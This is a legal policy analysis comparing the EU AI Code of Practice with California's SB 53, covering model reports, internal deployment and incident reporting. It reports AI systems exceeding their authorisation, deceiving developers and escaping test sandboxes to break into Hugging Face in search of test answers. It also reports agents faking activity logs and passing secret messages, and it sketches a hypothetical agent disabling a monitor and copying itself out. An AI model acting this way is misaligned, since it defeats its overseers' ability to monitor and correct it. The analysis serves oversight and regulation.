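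Two further measures cover information from outside the company's own assessment. Under Measure 7.4, the signatory includes any available reports from its independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose those evaluators. The evaluators keep control over publication. If the signatory arranges it, they can also send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.5, the signatory reports material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency or chains of thought that are harder for people to read.

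In California, by contrast, a large developer must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also summarise an evaluator's findings if the evaluation was one of the assessments under its framework, but it does not have to publish the evaluator's report.

Small and medium-sized signatories may give less detail in a Model Report, but only as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. They still have to address every item, including the justification.

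### Deadlines and customer testing

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the signatory considers the model safe and describe the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results. For a model launched on Tuesday 22 September 2026, the full report could arrive as late as Tuesday 13 October. The AI Office might have little evidence for checking the company's justification during those three weeks.

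SB 53 has no such delay. A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except when access is given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That exception can be hard to apply to customers who test a model before launch.

Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that one customer used the model before its release to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. The customer got real work done, but Anthropic's main purpose may have been to learn how the model performed. If so, this was not yet deployment. That argument would be weaker if a company gave hundreds of customers "test" access for months at its normal prices.

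### When a report must change

Under the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report within a reasonable time if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. Examples include a condition it listed coming true, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the signatory itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

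Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They do not have to if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

Section 22757.12 does not require a developer to correct a transparency report when it learns something new about an unchanged model. Anthropic's risk ratings in 2026 show how a developer's assessment can change. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the model's overall alignment risk, the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as very low. By 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater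 uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Under the Code, Anthropic would have had to consider whether those incidents materially undermined its justification for Opus 5, a similar model already on the market. It might reasonably have concluded that a low risk was still acceptable. Under SB 53, it would have to publish a new report on Opus 5 only if it substantially modified the model.

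### What the public can see

Signatories send the full Model Report to the AI Office, which, according to the Code's recitals, will treat their information in line with Article 78, the AI Act's confidentiality provision. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of each Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories do not need to publish one for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

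The condition of necessity leaves signatories a lot of discretion. A company could argue that a public summary would add nothing to safety because the AI Office already has the full report. A broader reading of necessity is better, because companies that build products on the model need to know its weaknesses, and outside researchers may notice mistakes the developer missed. The recitals support this reading. In them, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream companies and of engaging academics and civil society in understanding a model's effects.

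SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a report on the model anyway, so the argument matters less for such developers than it seems. European readers can therefore get information under Californian law that the Code might not give them. However, SB 53 does not cover harmful manipulation or models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In those cases, what the public learns still depends on what the signatory considers necessary.

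The developer publishes its transparency report and does not file a fuller version with the state, so California officials see the same report as the public. Only the summaries of risk from internal use go to OES in confidence.

### Redactions and records

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. For each redaction, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

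For example, a developer might find that its model is especially good at helping with one step in growing a particular pathogen. The developer could black out the pathogen and the step if it added a note such as "We removed details of a biological capability because they could help someone cause harm," but it could not simply delete the sentence.

This rule probably affects transparency reports less than it affects frameworks. Large developers only have to summarise their assessments in transparency reports, and they can leave a detail out of a summary without redacting it. The developer in the example could write that the model "gives some help with biological tasks" and have no redaction to explain. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements limits what a summary can leave out.

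Under the Code, the AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that bind the signatory. A signatory therefore cannot withhold its six-month plan from the Office as a trade secret. In the public summary, it can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and the Code does not require it to mark or explain what it has removed. A company that publishes one document for both regimes should explain its redactions, as California requires.

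Signatories must also keep more records. For at least ten years after the model goes on the market, they must keep detailed descriptions of its architecture, its evaluations, its safeguards and, as far as they know, how it fits into larger AI systems. California's five-year rule in section 22757.12 covers only redacted information, so that section doesn't require a developer that redacts nothing to keep its test records.

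### Reusing a system card

Developers were publishing system cards, public documents on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, before either regime applied. SB 53 allows a developer to publish the required information as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card", and does not limit that document's length. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, so a reader who wants to know which languages the model supports may have to search for the answer.

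The Code also allows signatories some reuse of existing material. A Model Report can refer to relevant information already given to the AI Office in other reports or notifications, and can link to the model specification and external reports. A signatory can even submit the whole Model Report as a public link. In practice, a signatory could send the AI Office its system card with a confidential supplement containing the remaining items. The AI Office must be able to see everything the Code requires, so referring to a public document is not enough if required information has been redacted from it.

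One report can also cover several models if readers could not understand the risk assessment for one without the others. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a simpler case because they have identical weights and differ in their safeguards. A signatory could describe them as two versions of one model, and would then explain how the risks differ between the generally available version and the one for vetted users.

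Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models together and appear on a separate schedule. In each system card, it discusses how the new model changes the latest Risk Report's conclusions. This avoids repetition, but someone who reads only the card sees how the assessment changed without all the reasoning behind the original.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and California's list

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company says in the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) that it assessed the risks under both its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP, its own policy on catastrophic risk) and its Frontier Compliance Framework. It names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

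The cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 share much of their introductory text, so they are a good guide to how Anthropic usually reports routine facts. They do not prove what the company wrote about Opus 5.5.

| California item | What Anthropic supplies | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Website | anthropic.com | Opus 5.5 card |
| Contact | Link to a support page | Two earlier cards |
| Release date | 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 card |
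| Languages | "Multilingual", with quality that varies by language | Two earlier cards |
| Output | Text only | Two earlier cards |
| Intended uses | Gains in coding, computer use, mathematics, science and long professional tasks | Opus 5.5 card |
| Restrictions | Link to the Usage Policy | Two earlier cards |
| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, misalignment and cyber | Opus 5.5 card |
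| Results | A conclusion for each of these areas | Opus 5.5 card |
| Third parties | External testing, with two evaluators named | Opus 5.5 card and launch post |
| Other steps | Expanded biological safeguards and a wider margin against jailbreaks | Opus 5.5 card |

The four summaries for large developers are the strongest part. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judges that the model can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but cannot replace the rare experts needed for new ones. Its stated reason is that the model shares several weaknesses that had ruled out the higher rating for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also reports no sign that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The executive summary alone contains much more than the four sentences that might satisfy SB 53.

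Compliance is less certain for the basic facts. SB 53 asks for the languages that the model supports, and "multilingual" does not name any. Anthropic could reply that a model trained on text from across the internet has no fixed list of languages. Naming the languages it has tested would be safer, and the earlier cards already contain a section on multilingual performance.

Intended uses raise a similar problem, because a gain in mathematical reasoning is a capability, not a use. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) gives a more useful list, including codebase migration, software audits, financial analysis and data collection. One sentence like this in a system card would solve the problem.

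Some of the restrictions are behind a link. The Code expressly allows links for some items, while SB 53 requires the transparency report to contain the restrictions and does not mention links. A court would probably accept a clear link to a public policy, but a short list in the card would remove the doubt. For Opus 5.5, the list should include Anthropic's rerouting of most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Help Net Security reports. Biological research organisations that find the safeguards too restrictive can apply for verification.

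Readers may also struggle to match the findings to the legal duty. SB 53 requires assessments under the company's California framework, which for Anthropic is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Both earlier cards have a chapter on the RSP but none on the compliance framework. A table linking each finding to a threshold in the compliance framework would make the card easier to check.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the Code's list

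Nobody outside Anthropic and the AI Office can fully carry out the same test for the Code. A signatory may include an item in its confidential Model Report but not in its system card, so a gap in the card is not evidence of a breach. From the public material, outsiders can learn only how much of the work Anthropic has made public.

| Measure | What Anthropic's public material supplies | What the Model Report would have to settle |
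|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Model and intended behaviour | Training process, comparisons with other Claude models, a link to the document setting out Claude's values | Architecture, all versions, the full system prompt |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Conclusions on the main risks, some with reasons | The full justification, its margins and when it would fail |
| 7.3 Evaluations | Results, including some without production safeguards | Whether all relevant results, human baselines and random samples are there |
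| 7.3 Safeguards and security | Biological and cyber safeguards | Their limitations, and the attackers that security should stop |
| 7.3 Next six months | Names of some forthcoming models | Techniques, assets, expected changes and new safeguards |
| 7.4 External reports | Names of two evaluators and one broad finding | The reports, and reasons for choosing the evaluators |
| 7.5 Wider risk landscape | Findings on how easily people can monitor a closely related model | Any new scaling laws, architectures or training techniques |

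Anthropic's "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" refers to classifiers that block more requests than they need to. The Code's safety margin must also allow for error in the tests, so cautious classifiers can be only part of that margin. Anthropic plans to make the classifiers less strict when they produce fewer false alarms. If it does, it will have to consider whether its justification still holds.

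Some of the evaluation results are unfavorable to Anthropic. When the company tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its extra production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is useful for comparing a model with and without its safeguards, as Measure 7.3 requires, but the AI Office would also need to know how much the production safeguards reduce the risk.

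A Model Report would also need more detail on containment. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 tried to get round its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in one evaluation, and Anthropic rated every attempt as low severity. Outsiders have to take that rating on trust. If the attempts materially inform the understanding of loss of control, the Model Report must include the records of them, so the AI Office can judge their severity for itself.

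These results are also quite uncertain. Exame reports Anthropic's warning that the model often seems to suspect it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The safety margin in a Model Report has to account for this.

The public evidence on harmful manipulation is less conclusive. Anthropic tests whether a model can plan and run a covert influence operation against simulated targets. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored within the range for the company's "Tier 2" manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and because it used no human targets. The equivalent version of Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Mythos 5.1 and above Opus 5, but this ranking does not establish whether it also fell within the Tier 2 range.

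None of this has to appear in a transparency report under SB 53, so the public is learning more than California requires. But in a Model Report, Anthropic cannot leave a result as "inconclusive". It must either find a better test or treat the tier as reached, and then justify why the risk is acceptable with its existing safeguards.

Exame reports that Anthropic expected to release Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within weeks. Product names help customers plan purchases, but the AI Office must also be told what techniques the company will use and how the next models may differ. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to keep those details private.

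Anthropic has been more open about the wider risk landscape. It disclosed that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The Code's examples for Measure 7.5 include a closely related change, in which the chain of thought becomes harder for people to read. If Anthropic had reported the finding only in its Model Report, other developers with similar models might not have known to look for the same problem.

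## Models used inside the company

A developer must provide both the transparency report and the Model Report when a model becomes available outside the company. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, and some models never leave the company. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, Pistillo (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He also cites METR's estimate from May 2026 that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of their best public ones.

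SB 53 expressly addresses internal use. The AI Act does not, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that a company never releases.

### How an unreleased model can cause harm

Staff can give an internal model access to resources that no customer would get. Pistillo explains that, to automate AI research, a model may need large amounts of computing power, the company's own code, and information about the company's security and oversight mechanisms. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, has improved Google's data centres, chip design and the training of the Gemini models.

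SB 53 singles out the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". For example, a company might ask an agent to speed up its training software while a monitoring program records the agent's commands for staff to check. If the agent finds that the monitor is causing a slowdown and disables part of it, staff will see a clean record and may give the agent wider permissions. The agent could then copy itself to an outside server or plant a flaw in the next model. This counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if the harm could reach the law's casualty or damage threshold.

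An internal OpenAI research model that the company did not intend to release played the main role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a Bulgarian news report, Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

Pistillo also describes a slower danger. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the result. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

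### California's three duties

SB 53 places three duties on large frontier developers.

The developer must review its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". Its framework describes how it conducts this review, as it does for a launch.

**Framework entry.** Catastrophic risk from internal use, including circumvented oversight, is one of the ten topics that the framework must cover.

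Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to OES in writing.

AGORA's copy of the statute does not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the computing power it consumes or how much it does unsupervised. Measured by number of users, three thousand employees who ask a model to summarise their emails are using it extensively. Five researchers who let a thousand copies of it rewrite training code overnight are probably running a much greater risk, but a company that counts only users would overlook them.

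Developers must send OES a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that hasn't done one has nothing to summarise. It can't avoid assessments altogether, because it must describe its approach to them in its framework and then follow that approach. But if the framework provides for one assessment a year, OES may receive nothing of substance in the other three quarters.

The timing also limits what OES can do with the summaries. Suppose staff start using a model on 5 January, the company releases it on 5 March, and the next summary is due on 31 March. OES would first read about the risks of internal use 26 days after the public release. SB 53 does not require the company to get OES's approval for a different schedule, although one summary every two years would hardly be reasonable.

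Few people will read these summaries, because OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know and they are exempt from public-records requests. SB 53 requires OES to review developers' incident reports, but not the internal-use summaries. It expressly allows OES and the Attorney General to send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but has no such provision for the summaries. The anonymised annual report that OES must produce from 2027 covers only incidents. Secrecy should make companies more candid, but if OES does not read a summary, nobody else is likely to notice a problem in it.

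New York's RAISE Act contains provisions nearly identical to SB 53's, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), so from January 2027 a company can probably send much the same summary to New York and California.

### When the EU duties begin

Under the European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its example framework, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from the start of that run. Any later development by the provider that builds on the same run is part of the same model's lifecycle.

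The Code (Samwald et al.) follows this approach. It refers repeatedly to "developing, making available on the market, and/or using" models, and Pistillo points out that the glossary defines use as use "by the Signatory or other actors". Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must therefore not keep using it in-house without acting on that finding.

The Code's reporting duties start later, because the deadline for the Model Report depends on when the signatory places the model on the market. The report must cover how the signatory has already used the model, but the AI Office may learn of internal use only after it has gone on for months. If the signatory never releases the model, the Code sets no date for a Model Report.

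### Does the AI Act cover a model that stays in-house?

The Code is a way to comply with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't already cover. The dispute is about whether the Act can cover a model used only inside the company.

The case against coverage starts with the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools people need to use it. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union" (Article 3(11)). The legislators evidently knew how to cover a company's own use, but in Article 2(1)(a) they did so only for systems. Article 3(63) also supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping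 before they go on the market.

Both sides rely on Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law's articles. Opponents of coverage cite the sentence that exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for "purely internal processes". But the exemption applies only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that drafts the minutes of staff meetings probably qualifies. A model that screens job applicants does not, and one that writes the code for the company's main product probably doesn't either.

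Supporters of coverage cite another sentence in the recital, which says that a model should count as placed on the market if its provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive route to coverage, because an internal model is of limited use until the company connects it to tools and data. Suppose a company gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent built on its own unreleased model. On this reading, the model counts as placed on the market because the agent is a system that the company has supplied for its own use in the Union.

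The recital also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This comes straight after the exemption for internal processes, which suggests that the exemption was not meant for the most capable models. Opponents of this reading can answer that an obligation is "relevant" only once the Act applies.

A more ambitious argument relies on Articles 3(9) and 3(10), which define placing on the market as the first supply for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company that supplies a model to its own staff for business purposes arguably does this. The Commission's guidelines give some support by listing a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Read with the recital, the example presumably means processes that are essential to a product or affect people's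 rights. Pistillo concedes that the argument strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that and putting into service.

He also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act ignored internal general-purpose models, it could cover an in-house system built on a narrow, harmless model but not one built on the most capable model in the world. That would be odd, though he acknowledges it might fit the generally lighter obligations the Act places on model providers.

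### The research exceptions

Even if the Act covers internal use, two exceptions may exclude some of that use. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 distinguishes this from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither kind of research.

Pistillo borrows a test based on the scale and purpose of research from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance per year. The AI equivalent might be a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception in the laboratory. A model that improves the training of the company's next product would not qualify as scientific research. Scale is the weaker criterion, as Pistillo recognises, because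 the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this as covering only work done before internal use begins. His reading fits the coding agent in Dublin, but the article is harder to reconcile with the Commission's view that risk assessment starts at pre-training. The two may be consistent if a company that intends to release a model must manage its risks from the start because it will have to account for them at release. It would then be unclear what happens to the duty if the company cancels the release.

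If only staff in San Francisco use the agent, the company has not supplied it for use in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign providers of systems whose output is used in the Union, for example by a colleague in Paris who works with the agent's research results. But that provision concerns systems, and the recital treats the model as placed on the market only if the system is put into service or made available on the market.

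*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the key boundaries as untested. For now, a cautious company should assume that the Act covers a systemic-risk model its EU staff use in their daily work. If only researchers in the United States use the model, the company can reasonably argue that the Act does not cover it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the launch, without giving a new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report.

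Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often on hard tasks but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation or telling users clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

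These faults matter just as much inside the company, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is hard for anyone to supervise. But Jain was explaining the standard for models that OpenAI releases to users. A company that cancels a launch can still train the same base model further or let its staff use it.

OpenAI's duties depend on what it does next and on whether GPT-6.1 Astra shares a pre-training run with GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. The version number is weak evidence that they share one, because companies choose version numbers for marketing. The table assumes that both models exceed the compute thresholds and that GPT-6 Astra is on the EU market.

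| What OpenAI does with GPT-6.1 Astra | SB 53 | EU, if the pre-training run is shared | EU, if it is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores it | Secure the weights as its framework describes | Part of a covered model's lifecycle | Probably not covered |
| Trains it further for a later release | Apply the framework's thresholds and safeguards | Continue only if the risks are acceptable | The same, on the Commission's view of the lifecycle |
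| Lets US staff use it extensively | Review, assess internal-use risk and send OES a summary | Continue only if the risks are acceptable | Disputed, with a weaker case for coverage |
| Lets EU staff use it extensively | The same as for US staff | Continue only if the risks are acceptable | Disputed, with a stronger case for coverage |

OpenAI does not owe a transparency report in any of these cases, because it has not deployed the model. If the pre-training run is shared with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI must also consider whether the test results materially undermine the reasons it gave the AI Office for accepting GPT-6 Astra's risks. If the run is separate, no Model Report is due, because OpenAI cancelled the launch that would have required one.

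California requires a summary only if OpenAI has assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use. The tests described in news reports may not count, because they seem to have measured whether the model was fit for customers. If OpenAI completed such an assessment on 28 September and follows the three-month schedule, OES should have the summary by 28 December.

We know from news reports that OpenAI tested the model and cancelled its release, but not whether staff use it extensively, whether OpenAI has sent OES a summary, or whether it has told the AI Office anything. A public-records request in California would not settle these questions. OpenAI's published framework describes what the company has promised to do about internal use, but outsiders can't tell from it whether OpenAI kept the promise in this case.

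### Internal-use reports in METR's framework

METR's example framework follows the Code in committing a company to produce a Model Report before it makes a model available on the market, so a model that stayed in-house would never get one. For California, METR added a section called "Internal use risk reports", which fills this gap. METR put this section in the chapter on Model Reports, which is sensible because a company can use the same evaluations for both kinds of report.

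The framework also starts risk assessment at pre-training and requires lighter tests "before using the model to run significant internal operations". The company must repeat the full assessment whenever the model's capabilities or the tools available to it change materially. A company that follows these rules will assess its internal models whether or not the AI Act turns out to cover them.

However, "significant" is no clearer than "extensively", so a company that copies this text still has to decide when internal use becomes serious enough for a review. It could require one when the model has 200 regular users, or when the model can change training code or monitoring software without a person approving each change. It would be wise to require a review when either condition is met, since a model with only five users can still disable a monitor.

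## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

A developer may also have to report an incident if its model disables a monitor inside the company. Both regimes require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. SB 53 mostly covers incidents in which somebody has already been hurt, while the Code also covers break-ins, stolen models and damage to property. In the summer of 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its case.

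### Critical safety incidents in California

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, section 22757.11(d) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Weights:** someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
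4. **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

An incident involving model weights or loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. The natural reading of the catastrophe category is that the harm must reach the scale in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. On that reading, a developer whose unsupervised agent destroyed $900 million of property but hurt nobody would have nothing to report under the catastrophe category.

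Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for a hearing on 10 August, omits it and mentions only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. A developer that relied on this summary would miss the category most relevant to a model that misbehaves during testing.

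The weights category leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody was injured, the company would not have to report the theft to OES. The theft would become reportable if someone used the stolen model to injure a person a year later, but the state would have lost that year to prepare.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

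- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Commitment 9 of the Code sets a reporting deadline for each of these outcomes and for serious cybersecurity breaches. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether someone steals them or the model copies itself out. Signatories must therefore report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt.

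A signatory that wants the benefit of the Code should report the theft of a model, even if the theft has no further consequences. The Code expressly names exfiltration and sets a deadline for reporting it, and its recitals call for an interpretation that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. Losing a valuable model may also count as serious harm to property. A signatory could still argue that such a theft is not a serious incident, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing ones, and the Act's definition in Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

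The EU rules also cover more deaths. Suppose a man kills himself after a chatbot encourages him to for weeks. SB 53 probably does not require a report, because the model has not escaped anyone's control and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. Under the Code, the signatory must report the death if its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to it, or if the signatory suspects this with reasonable likelihood.

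SB 53 is broader in one respect, because its deception category could cover a model that falsifies its activity logs to hide its actions from its developer, even if nobody outside the company is affected. In the EU this would probably be a near miss, which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A near miss does not need its own incident report.

### Deadlines

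| Regime | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | OES |
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | AI Office |
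| The Code | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | AI Office |
| The Code | Incident still unresolved | Update at least every four weeks after the initial report | AI Office |
| The Code | Incident resolved | Final report within 60 days | AI Office |

Signatories must also send their reports to national authorities where applicable. The Code allows later initial reports in exceptional circumstances.

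One event can fall into several rows. If a cyberattack on a hospital kills a patient, the signatory has five days to report the breach, though a death alone would allow ten. If the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupts the hospital's operation, the deadline is two days. It is unclear whether an outage that engineers repair within a week is "irreversible", so a cautious company would work to the two-day deadline.

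The EU deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that reads about an attack in the news has no deadline until it learns that its model was involved. The Code still requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but does not define discovery. Suppose a developer learns on 1 June that an agent has left its test environment, and on 20 June that the agent also forged its logs. The deadline is 16 June if the period starts when the developer learns of the escape, and 5 July if it starts when the developer learns of the forged logs. The later date is defensible because the event may be reportable only because of the forged logs, but reporting by 16 June avoids the dispute.

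### What the reports say, and who reads them

A report to OES must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. If the developer learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to.

The Code requires much more. To the best of its knowledge, the signatory's initial report must cover:

- when the incident began and ended;
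- the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material available on the model's role;
- the company's response;
- any action it recommends to the authorities.

The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It also covers patterns found in monitoring, such as a run of near misses. If the signatory does not yet know something, it must record that in its report. The signatory keeps its incident documentation for at least five years, while SB 53's section on incidents sets no retention period.

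Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal for incident reports and the confidential summaries on internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents there, but Cal OES can choose whether to review their reports. This discretion is a weakness because an outsider may be the first to notice an incident.

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, as it does internal-use summaries. Before sharing a report with another part of government, the Attorney General or OES must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. In the EU, incident reports are subject to the same confidentiality rules as Model Reports, and signatories may redact incident reports only as far as other EU law requires. The Code also recognises that reporting an incident is not an admission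 of wrongdoing, which SB 53's incident section does not say.

The public will learn about California's incidents mainly through OES's anonymised annual report. The first is not due until 1 January 2027, and OES's page does not have one yet. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because SB 53 covers so few companies. The report will include only incidents that OES has reviewed under SB 53, so it may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

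### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to the Assembly's background paper, the models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. They carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

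Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and disclosed three breaches on 30 July. Its representative told the August hearing that the company had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations while treating them as part of the exercise (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She said the breaches had not affected any customer data.

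| Legal element | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: stolen or altered weights causing injury | Fails: no reported injury | Fails: no reported injury |
| SB 53: harm on a catastrophic scale | Fails | Fails |
| SB 53: loss of control causing injury | Fails: no reported injury | Fails: no reported injury |
| SB 53: deception that subverts controls or monitoring | Probably met | Fails on Anthropic's account |
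| SB 53: outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception | Probably met | Probably met, but irrelevant without deception |
| SB 53: materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Doubtful, but irrelevant without deception |
| The Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Met | Probably met |
| Article 3(49): one of the listed harms | Uncertain | Uncertain |

SB 53's deception category is therefore the only one that could have required OpenAI to report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed in July whether the attack fit that category and found every element uncertain. The models might have been deceiving OpenAI or just using every available means to solve the task. The public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

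Evidence on that point emerged in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log is a clear example of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. Jonathan Snow, an OES official, had told the hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OES may have had other reasons for this view, but it should reconsider the deception category given METR's findings.

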